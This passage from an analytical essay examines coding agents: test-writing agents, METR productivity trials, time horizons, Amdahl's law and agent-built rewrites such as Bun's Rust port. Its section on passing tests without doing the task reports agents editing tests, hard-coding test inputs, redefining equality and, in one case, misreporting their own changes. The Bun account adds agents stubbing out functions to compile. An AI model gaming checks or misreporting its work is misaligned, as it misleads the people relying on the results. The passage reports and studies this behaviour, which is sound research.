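Tao and colleagues addressed this by giving the two jobs to separate agents. A test agent reads the description of the fault and writes a test without seeing any proposed fix. The harness confirms that the test fails on the faulty code, then locks the test. A repair agent, which can't change the test, revises its patch up to five times until the test passes. Both agents used the same small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They compared several combinations on SWE-bench Verified.

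| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.2% |
| Original | Original test agent | 57.3% |
| Original | GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 65.3% |
| With extra training | None | 68.3% |
| With extra training | Test agent with extra training | 72.6% |

Using a separate test agent without training made results worse. Only 22.2% of its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct fix, so the repair agent was often working towards the wrong target. Training raised that share to 62.2%. A second agent with a fresh context therefore helps only if it is good at testing. The trained pair gained 11.4 points over the starting point, 7.1 from better repair and 4.3 from the tests, but it used more computing than an agent working without tests.

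Engineers can measure a test's quality by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the test fails, which is called mutation testing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents this way, found that stronger models write fewer tests but target gaps in the existing tests more precisely. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent has checked its work.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

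An agent told to make the tests pass can sometimes do so without solving the problem. Zhong and colleagues measured this by changing tests to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring the answer 3 where the description implied 2. They told the agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed the changed tests must have cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that checked for the test's exact input, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer accordingly. A few redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded.

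Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory tasks, while adding the three points of legitimate success mentioned earlier. Stricter instructions helped a lot on short problems, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to flag the problem for a person and quit reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, though agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but it didn't stop agents from recognising a test's input.

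These rates don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work, where most tests can be passed honestly. The models are also more than a year old, but the behaviour has not disappeared. *AgentSWE*, published in October 2026, examines coding agents that build other agents, a job close to Dogan's. Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers questions about databases, and it could test its work on two sample cases. It delivered a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from those two cases and ran queries written for them. The script never called the language model meant to do the reasoning. In another run, GPT-5.5's final report described improvements to one script that it had made only in a discarded version. It delivered that script unchanged, although it had changed another part of the program.

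The same kind of feedback also led to a legitimate repair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored zero in its first round on a web-research task, traced the failure to a mismatch in how two programs exchanged messages, and fixed it. *AgentSWE* presents these as individual cases, not as measures of how often they happen.

### Patches that pass and still fail review

A program's maintainers may reject even an honest solution that passes good tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how often this happens. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI agents. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

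Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The average success rate was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automated testing.

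Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. More serious rejections were for patches that broke other code, or that passed the tests without fixing the reported fault. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of these problems, and notes that the agents had no chance to respond to reviews, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. Maintainers could also use Anthropic's skills to turn conventions into checks, but only the conventions they can put into words.

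### Checking an orchestrator

An orchestrator is harder to check than a bug fix, because its worst faults appear only when a machine crashes or two agents act at the same time. If two agents each take ten steps on shared data, their steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a demonstration tests only one of them.

Repeating the demonstration is a slow way to find rare faults. Suppose two updates collide and corrupt the data in one run out of a thousand. Twenty runs would have a 2% chance of revealing the fault, and the agent would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A service with a million sessions a day would hit the fault about a thousand times daily.

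Causing the failure on purpose is more efficient. In the earlier $500 payment example, a test could use a simulated bank, stop the orchestrator after the bank pays but before the confirmation arrives, restart it and count the payments. A toy version that keeps everything in memory would fail this test, and so would one that logs each step but sends no idempotency key. The test could then repeat the crash after every other step and deliver each message twice. When it finds a fault, it can report the exact crash point and order of messages, which gives the agent a specific failure to reproduce. *Code as Agent Harness* describes the same advantage in fuzzing, where the tool returns the input that crashed the program instead of just a failed result.

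Claude Code could probably write such a test in minutes, but someone has to think of the crash first. An agent that didn't consider it while writing the recovery code will probably leave it out of the tests too. A separate agent could write crash tests from the requirements before it sees the code, though Tao and colleagues' results suggest that those tests also need checking. Mutation testing is one way to check them. If an engineer removes the rule that only one component may write to the shared state and every test still passes, no test covers that rule.

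Test results can also change while the code stays the same, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists external services, hardware and unreliable tests as causes. An agent may reasonably rerun a failed test and move on if it passes. In an orchestrator, though, the occasional failure may be the collision itself, and the agent would be ignoring the only evidence of it. Anthropic goes too far when it calls a test that the agent couldn't rewrite "proof the bug is gone", because one pass proves little about a fault that appears once in a thousand runs.

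In the posts that The Decoder, Willison and PPC Land quote, Dogan doesn't mention whether Claude Code ran any tests during the hour. She could read the code to see whether the design included a saved log and a safe way to update shared data, but she would have had to crash the prototype to find out whether they worked.

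## How much faster coding agents make engineers

An engineer works about 2,000 hours a year. If Claude Code did one engineer's year of work in an hour, it was 2,000 times as fast. If five engineers had shared the work over that year, the ratio would be 10,000. In trials and company studies, the effect of AI on engineers ranges from a slowdown to slightly less than a threefold gain.

More careful counting reduces some of the difference. The hour covers only the first generation of the prototype. If Dogan spent two eight-hour days in total writing the prompt, reading the code and iterating, the ratio falls from 2,000 to 125. Brooks's factor of nine for production-grade systems reduces the year's work to about 220 hours and the ratio to 14. If the year had produced four such systems, the ratio would be about 3.4. Dogan gave none of these numbers, and ordinary assumptions about them change the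 ratio several hundredfold, so the ratio is weak evidence about the tool.

### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known controlled test, which METR ran between February and June 2025, before the improvements in Claude Code that Cherny described. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

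The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had forecast a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew which tasks would take longer but misjudged how AI affected those times. METR still asks engineers how much AI speeds them up because surveys are cheap, but METR (2026) warned when presenting one in May that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

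Dogan compared a year of work at Google with an hour of work with Claude Code. Both periods of work actually happened, whereas an engineer who claims to be five times faster with AI has to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. The weakness of Dogan's comparison is that the year and the hour produced different things.

Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. The projects averaged ten years old and more than a million lines of code, with many unwritten conventions that the AI didn't follow.

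None of this applied to Dogan, who started with an empty folder. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects. They cite an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues in which developers using GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server in 56% less time, or 2.3 times as fast. Those developers could see the tests their program had to pass, and the model had probably trained on many similar programs. Dogan's test was closer to Peng's trial than to Becker's, because she also asked for a familiar kind of system built from scratch, though a much larger one.

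### Why the second trial is hard to read

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February. The last column of the table shows the change in time as a relative speed, where 1 means no difference.

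| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. A growing share refused to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour. One said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put off others.

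Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight take two hours each without AI, and AI shortens them by 10%. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, so the developer is about three times as fast with AI. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the researchers see only the 10% saving.

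Some developers abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. Others ran an agent in the background while working on something else, and struggled to say how much time the first task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, which may help explain why METR's overall estimate was only about 6%. The paper also explores the effect of the missing tasks and developers, and reaches 20% using deliberately high values. Even this estimate covers only differences visible among the tasks developers submitted. METR called its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain and began redesigning the study.

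### Newer models and whole companies

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a new design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Everyone had the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot, and it measured the gain from one model over another, not over working without AI. Opus 4.6 was newer than any model Dogan could have used, so estimates from 2025 probably understate what engineers gain from agents today.

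Large studies of companies count output instead of timing tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses data up to March 2026, found that firms that adopted agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Finished tasks did not increase significantly, and Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The same research later showed 44% more code and 13.7% more finished tasks, which is above the earlier 12% limit. Agents improved in the five months between the two sets of results, but the sample of firms also changed, so better agents may not account for the whole difference.

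In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, coding activity also rose much more than releases, which rose 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* gives a cumulative increase of up to 180% in coding activity, which led to 50% more projects. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

These counts can miss some of the benefit. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents and compared them with 228 developers whose projects had none. Their coding effort stayed about the same, but they wrote 76.8% longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more. The longer descriptions may just be agent-generated text, but if the extra tests are good, users get more reliable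 software even if the number of finished tasks doesn't rise.

AI companies report bigger effects on their own research but give outsiders less evidence to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, says that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace because research has many other bottlenecks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if confirmed, a doubling would be a thousandth of the speedup that Dogan's post implies when read literally.

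### Time horizons

The studies so far measure people working with AI. Dogan left much of the work to the agent, so the size of the job an agent can finish by itself also matters. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

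METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5, probably the model behind Dogan's prototype, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was the longest horizon METR had measured by mid-January. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. If Opus 4.5 completed a task of that length in an hour, it worked about five times as fast as a person.

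The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives its 95% confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats the human times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are guesses. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.5 between about two and eleven hours. The doubling time of the horizons barely changed in this reanalysis.

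The formula gives a rough idea of how Opus 4.5 would do on a job the size of Dogan's. The table uses a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and two illustrative values of β.

| Time a person would need | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 33% | 23% |
| 55 hours | 19% | 8% |
| 220 hours | 9% | 2% |
| 2,000 hours | 3% | 0.2% |

A coding agent could build a well-specified prototype that would take an engineer two days, but with a fair chance of failure. Success on a prototype that would take an engineer 220 hours would be unusual but not astonishing. If a hundred experts had tried one that size during the holidays, between two and nine would have had a success to post about. Dogan's success was also more likely because she could correct the agent, which METR's tasks don't allow, and because she was judging a toy version by its design rather than by a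 strict automatic test.

The lower rows are extrapolations. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The curve's assumption about how difficulty rises with task length also fails in places. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was therefore a much bigger step than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

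### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

Models have improved a great deal since Dogan's test. METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

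Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, so at the current rate a public model would have a one-year horizon in about 22 months, around September 2028. But that horizon would apply to tasks with a stated goal and a way to check the result. Google's engineers had to decide which goals mattered and which of several working systems met them best, and no test could settle the question.

The same report includes tasks closer to this kind of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Orchestrators differ from evaluations in that good public examples exist, but for both, an expert has to judge whether the design suits its purpose, and a model can produce a complete, well-built design that nobody wants.

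Work inside companies also seems harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures published in November: agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. A success rate near one half suggests a horizon of around three hours for that research work, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the lengths of task that models complete 80% of the time, and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimates are extrapolated from general capability scores, not measured directly by METR, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, so the true gap could be much smaller.

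Dogan's prototype was more like the benchmark tasks because it started from scratch, didn't have to fit into any internal systems and needed nobody else's approval. Turning it into something Google's teams could use would be more like the internal work.

### Amdahl's law

A large gain in writing code can produce a small gain for a whole project. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this in 1967 for computers that speed up only part of a calculation. If p is the share of work that is coding and s is how many times faster coding becomes, then

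total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Brooks's limit of 1/(1 − *a*) is the special case in which the tool removes all the work it applies to.

Suppose a project takes one engineer a year, or 2,000 hours, and 30% of that time goes into coding. If an agent does the coding 100 times as fast, those 600 hours shrink to six, but the other 1,400 remain. The project then takes 1,406 hours, or about eight and a half months instead of twelve, for a total speed-up of 1/0.703, or about 1.4. The table shows how the speed-up changes with the share of time spent coding.

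| Share of work that is coding (p) | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When coding is 30% of the work, making it ten times as fast gives nearly all the benefit that faster coding can provide. For the work as a whole to go 2,000 times as fast, coding would have to make up at least 99.95% of it.

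Dogan hasn't said how much of the year went into coding, so 30% is an assumption. The company studies allow a rough check. If 180% more coding activity means that coding became 2.8 times as fast, and releases rose by 30%, the formula gives p = 0.36. Chen and Stratton's later figures, 44% more code and 13.7% more finished tasks, give 0.39. Both calculations crudely treat the amount of code as a measure of speed, and their data come from ordinary software work. A year spent comparing architectures might well involve less coding.

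Dogan's weekend prototype required different work from her team's year-long project. She already had a view of the best design and didn't need anyone's agreement, so nearly all the remaining work was coding. An agent could do the coding 100 times as fast and still shorten the original project by less than a third.

### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work takes the same time, but coding agents can lengthen or shorten it. Companies that adopted agents took longer to review the extra code. Suppose coding is 30% of a project and becomes 100 times as fast. If everything else takes 10% longer, the total speed-up falls from 1.4 to 1.3. If everything else takes 50% longer, the project finishes later than it would without the agent. The estimates of p from company data are probably too low, because slower reviews hid part of the gain from faster coding.

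Fast coding can also shorten the rest of the work, because engineers can compare prototypes, as Fung's team does, instead of debating designs. If that halves the time spent on everything except coding, the total speed-up rises from 1.4 to 2.8. Most of this gain comes from better-informed decisions, and the formula would not capture it if p were measured from how engineers worked before they had agents.

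The formula also compares two ways of doing the same work, but people with agents choose different work. Some of METR's participants said they now took on tasks that suited AI, and the time they saved on those tasks may not match the value of the results. An engineer might also use an agent to build a tool that wouldn't have been worth a month of effort. The formula counts that month as saved, but without the agent the engineer would have skipped the tool and lost only its value.

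Running several agents at once also breaks the assumption that an engineer does one thing at a time. Suppose a task would take an engineer two hours by hand. An agent takes three hours, but needs only 20 minutes of the engineer's attention. Each task then finishes an hour later than it would by hand, but if six run in parallel, the engineer spends two hours in total and has all six results in roughly three to five hours, instead of twelve.

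## Later rebuilds whose code can be inspected

In 2026 several engineers ran large numbers of agents in parallel on a single program and published far more about the work than Dogan did about her prototype. Four of these projects have published figures for time and cost: a C compiler, a copy of a web framework, a port of the JavaScript tool Bun, and a port of the software behind GitHub's coding agent. Every builder had a commercial reason to report success. Anthropic, which sells Claude, employed the engineers behind the compiler and the Bun port. GitHub sells Copilot, and Cloudflare, which copied the framework, benefits when websites move to its servers. But outsiders can check much of what they reported, because the source code of the compiler, the framework copy and Bun is public.

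Companies rarely announce rewrites that fail, so these cases show what agents can do under good conditions and not how often they succeed.

### A C compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes an experiment in which sixteen agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks. Carlini wanted it to behave like GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, and to compile the core of the Linux operating system. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

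Carlini's harness was a simple orchestrator in which no agent directed the others. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and the harness started a new session.

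This worked while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to divide. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all sixteen agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC as a reference. It compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

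Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the agents, though he doesn't say how many hours he spent in total. The word "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is therefore fair.

The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. It builds a working Linux for three families of processor and compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. But it has serious limits. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux starts with a piece of code that must fit within 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. The code it generates with every optimisation on is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits and mostly failed, because new features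 and fixes kept breaking old ones.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the published code. According to Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as agents automate implementation.

Carlini had given the same job to earlier models. Opus 4.5, which probably wrote Dogan's prototype, was the first to produce a working compiler that passed large test suites, but the compiler couldn't build any large real project. Someone who tried it on a few short programs would probably have seen nothing wrong. The same model could have written an orchestrator that impressed an expert in a demonstration but failed under a real workload.

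### Cloudflare's copy of Next.js

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, but its build tools make it hard to run on Cloudflare's servers. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, describes vinext, a replacement that offers developers the same functions and conventions on top of Vite, an existing build tool. Cloudflare had tried to build such a replacement once before. This time Faulkner directed the work alone, and it took less than a week and more than 800 agent sessions, and cost about $1,100.

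Faulkner and Claude first spent a couple of hours planning the architecture. Faulkner then defined one task at a time and let the agent write the code and its tests. If the tests passed, he merged the change. If they failed, he gave the agent the errors. Other agents reviewed the changes. Faulkner made the architectural decisions and regularly had to correct the agent, which sometimes confidently wrote features that didn't match what Next.js does. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, said in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* that no human hands had touched the keyboard, which may be nearly true of the code alone.

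Faulkner could spot these mismatches because Next.js already existed. Its developers had published thorough documentation and thousands of tests, some of which he copied. By the announcement, vinext had more than 1,700 short tests and 380 that ran in a browser, and it covered 94% of the Next.js interface. Faulkner names four conditions that made the project possible: a well-documented target, a comprehensive test suite, Vite as a foundation and a capable enough model. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of them had been missing.

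Cloudflare's description of vinext as a framework rebuilt "from scratch" is generous, since Vite already did much of the hard work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* also criticizes Cloudflare for burying the project's experimental status midway through the announcement. InfoQ included that status in its title, *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026). One customer was already running vinext on a beta version of the US government site CIO.gov, but no site had tested it with heavy traffic. It also couldn't build static pages in advance, a feature many sites rely on.

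Cloudflare measured builds up to 4.4 times as fast as with Next.js, on a single test application. Faulkner published all this within days of starting, before anyone could know which faults wider use would reveal. The copied tests can't rule out such faults, because the Next.js developers wrote them to catch mistakes in their own code, and a new implementation can fail in ways they had no reason to test for.

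### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in releasing memory caused many crashes and leaks. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run, but Sumner thought that porting Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust would take three engineers about a year.

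*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a rewrite that took 11 days in May, used an early version of Claude Fable 5, and cost about $165,000. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that the rewrite took much more than a one-line prompt. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide matching patterns in the Zig code to Rust patterns. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

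One agent translated each file, and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code had compiled, but a reviewer noticed that a function released memory that another part of the program still needed. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

Running so many agents also caused problems. Soon after the full translation began, several agents ran Git commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner asked them to make everything compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. The shared machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner usually responded by changing the agents' instructions and letting them repair the code.

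The agents could measure their progress because Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript and works with either version. On Linux it makes nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

The suite still missed 19 faults, all of which Bun's developers have since fixed. In one, the Zig code used an "assert" statement both to check a value and to add a file to a list. The matching Rust statement looks almost identical, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list, and live reloading broke for some websites, although the code worked in the developers' own builds.

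Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, has a lower opinion of the program the agents copied. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that Sumner, in his early days with Zig, moved fast and learned a great deal but produced mediocre engineering. Kelley has an interest in defending his language, but his remark points to a limit of using an old program as the reference, since a faithful port copies its mistakes. Sumner reports one such case, an indexing error that the agents carried over from the Zig code.

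Sumner's estimate of the time saved is a guess, since nobody did the port without agents, and the developers in METR's trial guessed badly about their own time savings. If his estimate is right, the port would have taken about 6,000 hours of engineering. If Sumner worked twelve hours a day for 11 days, he was about 45 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, that is possible only if the agents took over at least about 98% of the work. This is believable for a port, because the old program already defines nearly everything the new one should do.

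### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub's project is the closest to Dogan's in subject. The Copilot runtime, the harness behind GitHub's coding agent, manages sessions, runs tools and calls models for several products, including the terminal version of Copilot. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) gives GitHub's account of moving the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub says the rewrite wasn't practical before agents.

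According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the work took about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company Microsoft, counted about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

Toub's team replaced one component at a time while the rest of the runtime stayed in TypeScript. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port, more than one a day, so it never had to switch every user to a new program at once. Sumner ported a program of similar size in about a ninth of the time by translating everything before releasing any of it. The difference in time is weak evidence of how fast the agents wrote code, since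 GitHub's schedule also had to fit reviews and releases.

GitHub promoted the port on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense and admits using a similar title for a video. Toub led the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the runtime. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

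In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another application, an option users still had to turn on. GitHub has a public repository for the kit developers use to build on the runtime, but it is unclear whether the company has published the runtime's source, so this case relies more on the company's claims than the other three do.

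### The four projects beside Dogan's prototype

Blank cells mark details that the builder didn't report.

| | C compiler | vinext | Bun | Copilot runtime | Dogan's prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of correct behaviour | Test suites and GCC | Next.js documentation and tests | Zig version and its test suite | TypeScript version | Three-paragraph description |
| Human role | Carlini built the harness and tests | Faulkner planned and corrected the work | Sumner planned, monitored and read part of the code | Toub led, teammates reviewed and built connections | Dogan wrote the prompt, judged the result and kept iterating |
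| Time | Two weeks | Under a week | 11 days to the merge | About 14.5 weeks | An hour for the first version |
| Cost of the model | Just under $20,000 | About $1,100 | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | |
| Lines of code | About 100,000 | | About 780,000 | More than 800,000 | |
| How the builder judged success | 99% of most test suites, working Linux | More than 2,000 tests, 94% of the interface | Whole test suite on six platforms | Automated tests, review and benchmarks | Dogan's opinion of the design |
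| Limits and defects | Inefficient output, needs GCC for some steps | Untested at scale, no pages prepared in advance | 19 faults, since fixed | Fastest mode still optional | Not production-grade |
| Public source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

The hour in the last column represents much less machine work than any other entry in that row. Carlini's 16 agents could have run for up to 5,376 agent-hours in two weeks (16 × 14 × 24), and Sumner's 64 for up to 16,896 in 11 days. Neither group ran at full capacity throughout, but even a tenth of those totals would be hundreds of times Dogan's hour, assuming she ran a single agent.

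Most of that work went into reading code. Sumner's agents took in about 113 tokens for every one they wrote, as they reread files, reviewed changes and studied error messages. The cost per line is similar in the three largest projects, at about 20 cents for the compiler, 21 for Bun and 15 for the Copilot runtime. These figures cover only the model, not the engineers' salaries or, for the ports, what companies had already spent on the original programs.

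### What an orchestrator has in place of a reference

In all four projects, the agents could compare their work with something that already existed. Willison (2026) describes another example from the browser project Ladybird, which doesn't sell coding agents. One of its developers used Claude Code and Codex to port part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port took two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, and came to about 25,000 lines. The developer estimated that it would have taken several months by hand.

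Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application serves as a specification. New software is harder because people often learn what they want only by trying it. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour of the old system.

The compiler is a partial exception. The agents had no old code to translate, and they had to design 100,000 lines themselves. But the correct behaviour of a C compiler is well established, so they could check their work against thousands of public tests and use GCC to settle many questions the tests left open. So agents can design a large system without copying one if they have a reliable way to tell whether it works.

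An orchestrator has this for only part of its behaviour. For example, a crash should never lead to a second payment, whatever design Google chose. Engineers can write tests for rules like this before they choose a design, and agents could work through the failures as Carlini's agents did.

Tests like these can't settle the disputed choices, such as whether a model should plan the work. A team can write tests for either option only after choosing it. It could test a port of any of Google's earlier versions against the original, but that wouldn't show which version to choose.

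Even an agreed reference can go out of date quickly. A complete test suite for the first version of AX would have failed the redesigned version two months later, even if the redesign worked exactly as its developers intended. Bun's tests stayed useful because Sumner deliberately kept Bun's behaviour the same.

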